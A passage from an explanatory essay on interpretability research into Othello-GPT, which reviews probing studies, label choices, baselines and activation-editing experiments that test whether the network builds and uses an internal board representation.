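equals 2 when $u$ and $v$ agree, which means the disc is black, and 0 when they differ. Li and colleagues' two-layer probes could therefore have read two linear features and combined them, in which case the nonlinear step took place in the probe and not in the network.

The first linear probes would have worked if the network had also stored each disc's colour as a linear feature, but this would have helped little in predicting moves. The rules of Othello are the same for both sides, and Othello-GPT predicts moves for both. With mine/yours coding, a single neuron can detect "this square is empty, the next one is yours and the one beyond it is mine" on every turn, whereas black/white coding would require one neuron for Black's moves and another for White's.

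Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Their example is a neuron that holds the square of a distance. It could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the choice may depend on which quantity the network uses later. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researcher may have probed for it in the wrong form. Sudoku has no opponent, so its natural labels are different again.

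Nanda and colleagues describe the new labels by turn number, with black discs as "mine" on odd turns and white discs as "mine" on even turns. After a forfeit, the labels no longer match the player about to move. If they follow turn numbers strictly, a network that tracks the right player will seem to have every disc wrong until another forfeit restores the pattern. Nanda and colleagues did find that their probes became less accurate near the end of games. They could not tell whether the network had stopped computing a perfect board because simpler rules were enough, or used simpler rules because it had trouble computing the board. Mislabelled turns might also explain part of the drop.

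### Much smaller networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, obtained nearly the same results for the 8-layer design. The table gives the error rates of their linear probes after each layer, in percent:

| Labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | 24.3 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
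| Mine/yours/empty | 9.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the new labels, the error rate falls by more than 40% at each of the first six layers and then levels off, whereas with the old labels it does not change from layer to layer. The network seems to compute the board state gradually and to finish before its last layers.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads, on more than 20 million random games. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time on 500 validation games. Probes on the first layer scored about the same whether the network had one, four or eight layers. In the 8-layer network the first layer's error rate was 9.2%, so a one-layer network should have about six wrong squares on a typical board. It evidently makes mostly legal moves without an accurate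 board. Some errors do not affect which moves are legal, and the network may also rely on rules of thumb that do not involve the board. Probing cannot distinguish between these explanations. When Hazineh and colleagues altered the networks' internal boards, the results for shallow networks differed from those for deep ones.

### What a probe has to beat

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well one could do from cruder information. Nanda and colleagues included a baseline that guesses each square's most common content at that turn number in 60,000 training games, and it was right 61.8% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of baselines for probing, includes one that is harder to beat. It uses where each player has placed discs but ignores all flips, which amounts to applying the tic-tac-toe formula to Othello. The table gives these figures as error rates. The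 first and third rows follow from the disc count above.

| What the answer is based on | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: always "empty" | 53% | 53% |
| Square and turn number (Nanda and colleagues) | 38% | 38% |
| Which squares are full, with a coin toss for each disc | 27% | 27% |
| Who placed each disc, ignoring flips (*How High Is 0.6?*) | 24% | 20% |
| Linear probe, untrained network (Li and colleagues) | 27–29% | – |
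| Linear probe, trained network (best layer, across the four studies) | 20–26% | 0.4–1.4% |

With black/white/empty labels, a linear probe on the trained network is about as accurate as ignoring every flip. *How High Is 0.6?* checks this by giving one probe both the record of placements and the activations. Adding the activations changed the accuracy by −0.1 percentage points with black/white/empty labels, but raised it by 18 points with mine/yours/empty labels. The results come from only 1,000 games, split between training, validation and testing, but the difference is far too large for that to matter. The activations therefore represent the effect of the flips linearly under the mine/yours/empty labels. A linear probe on Othello-GPT reaches 99.6% accuracy, which would be unlikely if the network left out discs that don't affect the current legal moves. Some researchers suspect that networks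 recover only enough of the board for the next move, but that suspicion arose from other transformers, and Othello-GPT's result may not apply to them.

For the old labels, Li and colleagues reported 20%, while the later studies all found about 25%. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues describe splitting individual pairs of activations and squares, rather than whole games, between fitting and validation. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one new disc and a few flips, so a probe could be tested on boards almost identical to ones it was fitted on. Holding out whole games prevents this overlap. This overlap did not affect the main conclusion about two-layer probes, which did just as well on the held-out games of Nanda and colleagues.

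The two main papers disagree much more about the untrained network. Li and colleagues' probes classified 71% to 75% of squares correctly from its activations, while Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%. The change of labels cannot explain the gap, because always answering "empty" is right about 47% of the time under either coding. Nanda and colleagues do not explain their low figure, which is close to the one third expected from guessing at random among three labels. Their probe formula has no constant term, so a probe could fail to learn even a fixed answer if the activations had no constant component. Or they may have fitted the probe to the trained network and then applied it to the untrained one, as they did with the trained network's output layer in a separate test of move predictions.

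A black/white probe that is right 75% of the time looks much better than a 35% baseline, but it is only two points better than Li and colleagues' 73% baseline, so theirs is the safer one to use. The mine/yours probe is far more accurate than either baseline.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network holds a second copy of the board. It fitted a probe for each square on activations from the end of layer 5 in 50,000 games, and reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 test games. It then removed the two directions that each square's probe used and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe was right only 33% of the time, which the paper takes as confirmation that the board representation is unique. The drop suggests that there is no second linear copy at that layer, but the 33% is hard to interpret. It is again below the score for always answering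 "empty", so either the new probe was badly fitted or the score gave the three labels equal weight. The test also couldn't detect a nonlinear copy.

Limiting the probe's power matters as much as comparing it with baselines, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of hidden units in the probe. Their results for the untrained network are evidence against the worst case, in which the probe replays the game from stored moves. The untrained network's activations also contain the moves, yet the two-layer probe was barely better on them than the linear one. But a probe can beat its untrained baseline by a wide margin and still do part of the computation that a researcher credits to the network. In this case the probe was computing an exclusive-or, which the control could not reveal because an untrained network has no mine/yours feature for the probe to combine with the turn.

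### Comparing networks with each other

Yuan and Søgaard object to probing because probes can pick up spurious correlations, do not show how a network arranges its information overall, and therefore miss some of what one would expect from a model of a board, such as the spatial relations between squares. Good baselines largely answer the first objection. The other two are fair, because 64 separate probes could all work perfectly even if nothing in the network represented c4 and c5 as neighbours. Li and colleagues had plotted the directions from their probes and found something like the grid of the board, but such a plot does not measure how closely the two match.

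Yuan and Søgaard's alternative is to compare different language models after training them on Othello. They take the final-layer vectors $F_1$ and $F_2$ that two models produce for the same move lists, and look for the linear map that brings them closest together:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

Yuan and Søgaard then calculate the average cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and their targets, which is 100% if every mapped vector points in the same direction as its target. One version fits the map using matching positions from 1,000 games. Another uses no matched pairs and finds the map with the help of an adversarial network. On synthetic games, the seven pairs of models scored between 74% and 93% with matched positions and between 73% and 97% without them. In the sample positions they show for two of the models, the square whose vector is closest to that of the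 model's preferred move is next to it on the board.

Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but that seems too generous. Two networks that stored only a record of the moves would also be easy to map onto each other, so high similarity does not show that the networks share a board. The six networks compared had also learned from only 20,000 games. At that stage, their top predictions were illegal in 27% to 38% of synthetic positions, compared with less than 0.1% for the same designs after training on the full data, so what they shared was probably not an accurate board. The comparison is more useful as a sign that quite different designs arrive at related solutions.

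### Separating the square from the colour

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, measured the spatial arrangement directly. A linear probe learns a separate direction for "c4 is mine" and for "c5 is mine", with nothing to indicate that both concern ownership or that the squares are neighbours. Their probe gives each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each label $c$ (mine, yours or empty) a vector $f_c$. A linear map $M$ turns the activations $h$ into a matrix $B$, and the score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

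$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c, \qquad B = M(h).$$

The probe used the same three label vectors for all 64 squares and the same 64 square vectors for all three labels. With 52 numbers per square vector and two per label vector, it was right on about 99% of squares. It had 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

The real saving is smaller because, as Lee and colleagues point out in an appendix, three probabilities that sum to one need only two independent scores. A linear probe without that redundancy would have $64 \times 2 \times 512 = 65{,}536$ weights, so the new probe uses about 14% fewer. They also compressed the linear probes with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method. At the new probe's size, the compressed probes were right only 85% of the time, and they take the new probe's higher accuracy as a sign of structure beyond simple compression.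 But they compressed the linear probes after training, while the new probe was trained under its size limit from the start. A linear probe trained under the same limit would have been a fairer comparison.

The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence than the probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained two control probes. For the first, they used boards whose squares had random, independent contents. For the second, they used realistic boards but replaced Othello-GPT's activations with an artificial code that gave each combination of square and label its own random vector. Both probes reached 99% accuracy on their own data, so accuracy alone cannot show that the vectors reflect anything about Othello-GPT.

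For each square, Lee and colleagues then found the squares with the most similar vectors, taking as many as the square has neighbours on the board. With Othello-GPT's activations, roughly 60% of these were true neighbours, and most of the others lay on the same row, column or diagonal. The controls produced many more unrelated squares. Row and column distances accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity between pairs of squares for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial code and 3% for the random boards. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the boards themselves, probably because neighbouring discs often have the same owner. The rest reflects how Othello-GPT arranges its activations, even though its training data didn't directly show which squares are adjacent.

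The linear directions in Othello-GPT can be factored into squares and labels, but Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model stores the two separately or multiplies them together as their probe does. A researcher had to know about squares and colours beforehand to look for this factorization.

### Why a perfect score means less in tic-tac-toe

In tic-tac-toe, marks never change, so the baseline that ignores flips is always right and no probe can beat it. A linear probe can read the whole board if the network keeps the two players' moves apart, which one attention head can do by attending to every second move. A perfect score therefore shows little more than that the network distinguishes odd turns from even ones. Comparison with an untrained network would not reveal this, because a trained network could win easily after learning only to separate the turns. The untrained network's attention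 is nearly uniform, so a probe can tell which cells are full but not reliably who owns them.

A linear probe's success can depend on whether marks are labelled as X and O or as "mine" and "yours". A head that always attends to odd turns picks out X's marks, while a head that attends to the moves of the player about to play picks out "mine". Converting between the two labellings takes an exclusive-or with the turn, which a linear probe can't compute, so a probe that fails with one labelling should be tried with the other.

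A researcher testing a probe on tic-tac-toe should hold out whole boards, along with every order of moves that leads to them. Holding out games is not enough, because many different games pass through the same boards. Nine cells with three possible contents allow at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ boards, and a linear probe on a 512-dimensional network has 13,824 weights for the nine cells, so it could plausibly memorize some of the boards.

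A better target in tic-tac-toe is whether X has won, because thresholding a weighted sum of the cells cannot identify wins. With the cells numbered 1 to 9 as before and O on 4 and 5, X has won with 1, 2, 3 and with 7, 8, 9, but not with 1, 2, 9 or with 3, 7, 8. The two winning boards together contain the same marks as the two others, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total. It therefore cannot be above a threshold for both winning boards and below it for both of the others. If a linear probe can still read wins from the activations on boards held out from the probe's training, the network must have computed something beyond a record of who played where.

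## Changing the internal board and watching the moves

Interventions can provide evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board, by changing that board and checking whether the predicted moves change to match. Even a near-perfect probe cannot show this, because the network's predicted moves play no part in training the probe.

### One disc changed

After Black's c4 and White's c3, Black has discs on c4, d5 and e4, White has discs on c3, d4 and e5, and Black is to move. Two possible edits to the internal board have different consequences:

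| Edit | Black's legal moves | Newly legal | No longer legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | c2, d3, e6, f5 | – | – |
| d4 changes from white to black | b2, c2, e6, f5, f6 | b2, f6 | d3 |
| c3 becomes empty | d3, e6, f5 | – | c2 |

With a black disc on d4, b2 and f6 become legal, because the white disc on c3 lies between b2 and d4 and the one on e5 lies between f6 and d4. d3 becomes illegal because it depended on flanking a white disc on d4. The list of moves is still c4, c3, so a network that worked out legality directly from the list, without using its internal board, should still predict c2, d3, e6 and f5.

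No legal two-move game fills c3 and c4 and leaves a black disc on d4. Black has to play c4 first, and White's reply at c3 always turns d4 white.

### Editing by gradient descent

Li and colleagues made their edits with the two-layer black/white/empty probe. They froze the probe's weights and adjusted the activations instead. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the last move, $p_\theta$ the probe and $B'$ the board with one square changed. Each step computes

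$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is high when the probe gives a low probability to the contents of $B'$. Its derivative shows how a small change in each of the 512 numbers in $x$ would affect the loss, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the probe's prediction matches $B'$.

Li and colleagues edited the activations after layer 4, ran the next layer, edited its output in the same way, and continued to layer 8. They edited only the activations at the last position in the list of moves, from which the network predicts the next move.

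Each test case consisted of a partial game, a square and its new content. Legal play could reach the position in 1,000 cases but not in another 1,000. Li and colleagues compared the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. When d4 turns black, $N$ is 5. A network that ignored the edit would still rank c2, d3, e6 and f5 highest, followed by some other square. Unless that fifth square was b2 or f6, the network would make four errors, by including two illegal moves and leaving out b2 and f6.

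Without an edit, the network averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. The edits reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Both lists contain $N$ moves, so each illegal move on the network's list displaces a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means at most 6% of the cases had any error.

Li and colleagues intended the unreachable boards as the harder test. Changing the internal board to a reachable one might only make the activations resemble those from another game, and the network could then give the moves it had learned for such games. It can't do this for an unreachable board, because no game leads to one. The error was lower on unreachable boards, but this doesn't mean they are easier, since the two sets of cases may differ in other ways.

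Whether a move is legal depends on a few discs in a line, and every line on an unreachable board can look ordinary. For example, white on c3 between an empty b2 and a black d4 is a common pattern in Othello, but it cannot occur after c4, c3. The result suggests that the network processes lines separately instead of recognising whole boards. It doesn't show that the network can handle a pattern of discs it has never encountered.

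### Editing by adding a vector

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the 2023 post that introduced the mine/yours coding, distrusted gradient descent as an editing tool, because such a powerful method can easily push a network far from its normal way of working. The linear mine/yours probe allowed him to use simple arithmetic instead. If $u$ is the unit vector that separates "mine" from "yours" on one square, then $u \cdot x$ is the network's coordinate for that square. Nanda reversed its sign and multiplied it by a factor $k$, which amounts to

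$$x' = x - (1 + k)(u \cdot x)\,u.$$

His first attempt, with $k = 1$ and a single edit after layer 4, worked well. Later cases needed other values of $k$, and one worked only after he moved the edit to layer 3. Changing two discs at once had a weaker effect. He considered these edits the weakest part of his investigation because he had only a handful of cases.

Nanda and colleagues then tested an even simpler rule on 1,000 cases. If $w_{s,d}$ is the probe's direction for label $d$ on square $s$, the edit at each layer is

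$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{s,d}.$$

To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction. The average errors per case were:

| Test | No edit | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changed, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 | – |
| Colour changed, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 | – |
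| Colour changed (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Disc erased (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For changes of colour, the two methods differ by one misplaced move per hundred cases. Vector addition did better at erasing discs. Erasing a disc directly contradicts the move list, because in the training games a square never becomes empty again once its token has appeared.

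The simpler method also makes the result easier to interpret. The vector for turning d4 into "mine" is the same in every game, but the moves that become legal depend on the other discs. The vector therefore cannot specify those moves, and the network has to compute them from the changed disc and the rest of the board. Gradient descent computes a new change for each position, so it is harder to be sure what that change contains.

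Neither the error count nor top-$N$ agreement measures how much probability each move receives. In his early experiments, Nanda found that newly legal moves tended to get less probability than moves that had been legal all along. Legal moves in his games had log probabilities of around −2, or about 14%, and illegal ones around −11, or 0.002%. An edit that raises a move from −11 to −4 makes it about a thousand times more likely, but its probability is still only 2%. The move could still rank above every illegal move, and the edit would then count as a complete success. Li and colleagues also compared the network's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the edited board's legal moves, and the results followed the same trend as the error counts.

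### Why one edit is often not enough

An edit changes the last position in the list, but attention in the later layers can still read the original information from all the earlier positions. In one example from Li and colleagues, the probe's output for a disc on c4 was the new colour immediately after the edit, then the old colour again after the next layer. They repeated the edit in later layers, and eventually the new colour persisted.

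Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may survive in the residual stream, or that the network may repair its computation after a disturbance, as larger language models sometimes do. In his post, Nanda mentions dropout as another possible cause. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form.

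The choice of the first layer to edit is a compromise. According to Li and colleagues, edits that start too early disturb layers that do not yet represent the board reliably. Edits confined to the last layers change the board that the probe decodes, but leave too little computation to turn it into moves.

### Which discs matter for a move

Li and colleagues used the same edits to draw what they call latent saliency maps, which show how much each square contributes to a predicted move. If the network gives move $m$ a probability $p_0(m)$ in a normal run and $p_s(m)$ after an edit to square $s$, the square's score is

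$$S_s = p_0(m) - p_s(m).$$

A high score means that changing the square makes the move less likely. For Black's c2 in the position above, the map should highlight the discs on c3 and c4, because changing the colour of either one makes c2 illegal, while changing any other disc does not affect its legality. In the synthetic model's maps, the squares that make the predicted move legal do have high scores, and the others almost always have lower ones. In the championship model's maps, many other squares also score highly, which Li and colleagues attribute to expert moves depending on features of the whole board.

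These maps can miss discs that the network uses, so they are better at showing that a disc matters than that it doesn't. If a move flanks two discs in one line, the map shows only the nearer one, because changing the farther one shortens the line but leaves the move legal. The problem is bigger when a move flanks discs in two directions. After c4, c3, d3, White can play c5, which flanks c4 vertically and d5 horizontally. Changing either disc leaves c5 legal because of the other, so both may score close to zero. A researcher would have to change both at once to see that they matter, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

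Hazineh and colleagues drew similar maps from edits at layer 6 only, and their maps included moves that were illegal in the actual position. Edits that should make an illegal move legal raised its score, and edits that should make a legal move illegal lowered its score.

### Replacing the whole board

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new copy of the network on 5 million random games, and it gave legal moves in 99.8% of positions. Adding a vector after layer 4 alone was often enough to produce the right moves, even when the edit changed two discs or placed a disc on an empty square.

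Some of these edits also changed squares that Baldwin had not intended to change. In one example, turning a corner disc on a1 from white to black should have had no effect on the legal moves. But the edit also turned b2 black on the internal board, and the network gave the legal move b4 a low probability. The cause is visible in the arithmetic. Adding $\alpha w_{s,d}$ changes the probe's score for label $c$ on another square $r$ by

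$$\alpha\, w_{r,c} \cdot w_{s,d},$$

which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Baldwin found that the directions for neighbouring squares tend to be similar. This may reflect how the network stores the board, or the probe may have learned to use neighbouring discs as clues. Li and colleagues had tried to prevent such side effects by adding a penalty for changes to other squares, but this did not clearly help. The average error varied between 0.19 and 0.77 for different strengths of the penalty, with no obvious trend.

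Baldwin's solution was to set all 64 squares at once. If $W$ is the probe's matrix and $b'$ lists the scores the probe should report for the new board, then

$$x' = W^{+} b',$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$, which works backwards from the scores to a set of activations that would produce them. This vector replaces the residual stream completely, and anything the probe does not read disappears. To choose realistic scores, Baldwin averaged the probe's outputs over many positions, a step the report itself calls unrigorous.

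Baldwin ran about 28,000 of these tests, each time replacing the network's internal board in one game with the board from another, and measured how much probability the network gave to illegal moves. The replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5. When Baldwin replaced the board earlier, the later layers mostly restored the original. When Baldwin replaced it later, the network lacked information it needed to calculate the legal moves.

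This comes closer than the single-disc edits to testing whether the network's output depends only on the board. If the middle layers also needed something like a separate list of patterns in recent moves, replacing everything with a bare board should have seriously damaged the network's predictions. Baldwin reports that in one example the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves, although its probabilities were imperfect. The test isn't complete, because later attention heads could still read the earlier positions of the original game.

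### An accurate probe and a failed edit

Baldwin also edited two features other than the board. The first was whose turn it is, which a probe could read with more than 99% accuracy. If White were to move after c4, c3, the legal moves would be b4, c5, d6, e3 and f4, and every "mine" disc would become "yours". Baldwin switched the turn after layer 1, and the network rebuilt its internal board to match over the following layers, with some mistakes. In one example, it gave high probabilities to all the right moves but also to two illegal ones. The edits worked least well in the first few moves of a game.

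The other feature was an artificial preference for one corner of the board. Baldwin generated 5 million games in which the players chose the legal move closest to that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A network trained on these games quickly picked up the preference from a game's opening moves, and a probe identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. Much of this accuracy may have come from the board itself, because discs pile up near the favoured corner. The same kind of probe reached 93% on the original network, which had not been trained on any biased games.

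Baldwin could not reverse the preference by adding the probe's direction. With edits at several layers, the move closest to the new corner sometimes became the top prediction, but the originally preferred move still scored well above the other legal moves. Stronger edits made the network give similar probabilities to all moves, legal or not. The edit also corrupted the internal board immediately, but later layers repaired it.

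The network clearly uses the players' preference, because its predictions follow it. The failed edit therefore shows that even a highly accurate probe may not provide a direction that controls the feature. So a failed edit does not prove that a network ignores a feature. The successful board edits are also more informative, since adding an accurate probe's direction does not automatically produce the desired output.

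### Where in the network and when in the game

Hazineh and colleagues tested how the effect depends on the layer and the length of the game. They trained an approximate inverse of their linear probe to turn an edited board back into activations. For each game they picked two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on the game followed by B, replaced the activations at one layer with those for the board after A, and compared the resulting scores with those from an ordinary run on the game followed by A, using cosine similarity averaged over 50 games.

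The replacement worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had no visible effect on the predictions, although probes are most accurate near the end of the network. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the network completes its board in the middle layers and uses it there. They suspect that the network relies on surface statistics late in the game, because far fewer continuations remain.

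They also report that one-layer networks contain a linear record of the board but do not use it, whereas a network with four layers and one head behaves much like the full model. The one-layer result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit comes after the only layer. Only the final linear map follows, and a weighted sum cannot detect the combination of discs that flanking requires, so even a network that used the board inside its single layer would fail the test. The same reasoning applies to the last layers of the 8-layer model, where an edit may come too late.

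### How an edit could mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that an edit can change a network's output in the intended way through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose that the activations differ between two inputs $A$ and $B$ along a direction $v_1$, but that nothing later in the network reads $v_1$. Another direction, $v_2$, could change the output but has the same value on both inputs. Neither carries the feature to the output. Now let $v = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ perpendicular unit vectors, and copy the coordinate along $v$ from $A$ into $B$:

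$$x_B' = x_B + \big(v \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big)v = x_B + \frac{\delta}{2}(v_1 + v_2), \qquad \delta = v_1 \cdot (x_A - x_B).$$

The difference along $v_1$ determines the size of the change, and the part of the change along $v_2$ alters the output. A researcher would conclude that $v$ carries the feature, even though the network never uses $v_2$ for that feature in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in an MLP of a language model, after training a direction to have the largest possible effect on the output. They argue that edits to the residual stream, where the Othello researchers made theirs, are less vulnerable. The risk is also lower for the Othello probes because they were trained only to read the board correctly. A direction such as $v_2$, which has the same value whatever the disc, does not help with that, so training is unlikely to include it.

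In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared ways of choosing a direction in language models and found that the training objective made a large difference. Their reference was copying the entire internal state from one input to another, which involves no training. Directions trained for a large effect often changed the output more than copying the entire state did. In one earlier experiment they cite, a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for the whole state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training the direction to match a natural effect instead of a large one removed most of the excess. They also note that another group disputes the dormant-pathway interpretation of the case that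 Makelov and colleagues found.

Othello researchers chose the strength of their edits and the layers to edit partly by what worked, although they did not train the directions themselves to affect the moves. A large enough $\alpha$ could push the activations beyond anything that occurs in a real game, and an error count based on the top $N$ moves would not detect this. A good control would take two real games whose boards differ only in the colour of one disc, copy the whole residual stream from one to the other at the edited layers, and check whether the added vector changes the probabilities by a similar amount. Hazineh and colleagues come close to this by comparing edited runs with genuine ones, but they use cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the scores. The control is also impossible for unreachable boards, because no game produces their activations.

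Even an edit that passed this control would not show that the network finds legal moves only by using its internal board. Editing five layers in a row may override a second method that would otherwise have contributed to the prediction. For example, edits still work late in the game, where Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network can also identify legal moves without first completing its internal board.

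## How Othello-GPT computes its board

Probes find a board in Othello-GPT's activations, and edits show that later layers use it. Neither method explains how the network gets from a list of squares to a board. Researchers have worked out part of the answer, helped by the fact that the board is stored in linear directions. The residual stream $x$ is a sum of vectors $c_i$, which come from the token lookup, the attention heads and the neurons. A probe's score for a statement such as "c4 is empty" is therefore a sum as well:

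$$w \cdot x = \sum_i w \cdot c_i.$$

Each term is the contribution of one part of the network, so a researcher can see which parts added the information. Most of these studies number the layers from 0, so their "layer 5" is the sixth layer.

### Which squares are full

To know which squares are full, the network only has to collect the earlier tokens at the current position. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this. When head $h$ attends to a move $m$, it adds a multiple of

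$$\mathrm{Played}_h(m) = E_m W_V^h W_O^h$$

to the residual stream. Here $E_m$ is the token's vector, $W_V^h$ turns it into the head's value vector, and $W_O^h$ turns that into the head's output. The expression contains only weights, so a researcher can calculate it without running a single game.

If this output records that someone has played on a square, it should point away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The effect also appears when the network runs, as the probe's accuracy at separating empty from full squares rose from 76.8% before the first attention layer to 98.9% immediately after it. Before that layer, a position contains only its own move and its place in the list. The probe could still reach 76.8% partly because the number of moves played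 is a clue to which squares are likely to be full.

Nanda and colleagues also examined individual heads by taking 4,569 partial games that contained a particular move, such as a4, and replacing that move with another while keeping the games legal. They measured how each first-layer head changed the probe's probability that a4 was empty. Which heads responded depended on which player had made the move. Two of the eight heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and three attend only to the opponent's.

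These heads indicate which squares are full and which player placed each disc. *How High Is 0.6?* estimates that a record like this, which ignores flips, gets about 20% of squares wrong. After Othello-GPT's first layer, the linear probe of Nanda and colleagues classified 90.9% of squares correctly, so the network has probably started to account for flips by then.

The heads pick out a player's moves by attending to every second turn. After a forfeit, a head that kept to this pattern would mix up the two players' moves. This might explain some of the network's mistakes late in the game, when forfeits are more likely.

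### Which discs have just flipped

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to separate these discs from all other squares. Most squares don't change on a given turn, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "not flipped". They therefore used the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of squares labelled "flipped" that really flipped, and $R$ is the share of flipped squares that the probe found. The score rose from 75% after the first layer to 97% after the sixth.

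To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the residual stream. If the network does use it, the predicted moves should then match a board on which that disc had kept its old colour. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. This is a large effect, but the standard colour edits removed almost all the errors.

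The result doesn't prove that "flipped" has a separate role. A disc that the opponent has just flipped is always "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so the two directions probably overlap, and subtracting one may partly subtract the other. A cleaner test would remove the part of the "flipped" direction that lies along "yours" and repeat the edit.

### Why the network cannot replay the game

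Knowing the previous board and the latest flips is enough to work out the new board, but a transformer can't update its board in this way after every move. Attention in one layer reads the earlier positions as they were after the layer before. If the finished board for move $t-1$ first appears after layer $k$, the position for move $t$ can't read it until layer $k+1$. Writing $k(t)$ for the layer in which the board after move $t$ is complete, replaying the game would require

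$$k(t) \ge k(t-1) + 1.$$

If Othello-GPT computed each board state from the previous one, using one layer per move, its eight layers would handle only about eight moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that a full game would need 60 layers. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe this as a general weakness of transformers, because each new state has to sit deeper in the network than the last, until no layers remain.

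However, some computations that look sequential have a parallel shortcut. Let $F_m$ be the function that turns the state before a move $m$ into the state after it. Replaying a game from the starting state $s_0$ means applying one such function after another. As Mozer and colleagues explain, there is sometimes a function $g$ that goes straight to the answer:

$$(F_{m_t} \circ \dots \circ F_{m_2} \circ F_{m_1})(s_0) = g(m_1, \dots, m_t).$$

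In tic-tac-toe, $g$ is the weighted sum that gives the content of each cell. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a shortcut exists for every finite automaton, with a transformer needing a depth proportional to only $\log T$ for $T$ inputs. For example, the network can combine the functions $F_m$ for neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Six rounds would cover 64 moves.

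This doesn't explain Othello-GPT, because the network in the proof must also get wider as the number of states grows. Each of the four centre squares has two possible contents and each of the other 60 has three, so there are up to $2^4 \times 3^{60}$ arrangements of discs, or about $7 \times 10^{29}$, but Othello-GPT's residual stream has only 512 dimensions. The model needs a shortcut that uses how Othello works, and a proof that a shortcut exists wouldn't show that training can find it. Mozer and colleagues make the same point about a related proof.

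The network seems to estimate the board at every position at once, then improve all the estimates in each layer. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes' directions were similar from one layer to the next, so a later layer can correct an earlier estimate by adding to it.

### Legal moves before the board

If Othello-GPT always worked out legal moves from the board, it should compute the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the earliest layer at which linear probes identified all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the top $N$ moves were exactly the $N$ legal ones. To get the moves at each layer, they applied the network's final linear map to that layer's output, a method called the logit lens.

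Early in the game, the network usually computed the full board before the legal moves. From about move 30, it sometimes computed the legal moves first, and this became more common as the game went on. This test may be too strict, since one wrong disc counts as a failure to compute the board even if it doesn't affect the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser standards, requiring either 90% of the squares to be correct or only the squares that make each legal move possible. The network still often computed the legal moves first.

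Late in the game, there may be easier ways to find legal moves. Few squares are empty, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. For example, a rule that combined "this square is empty" with "my discs surround it" could often give the right answer without identifying every line of discs.

Even with such rules, the network still uses its board representation. When Nanda and colleagues edited this representation in 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, so the predictions still followed the edited board. The network may have two separate methods, or its early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board, but the edits can't show which explanation is right.

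Whatever the network does at this stage, it works less well than before. Cao and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over 1,000 games and found that the probability of an illegal move rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The model's 0.01% illegal-move rate is much lower partly because that rate counts only top predictions.

### A bag of heuristics

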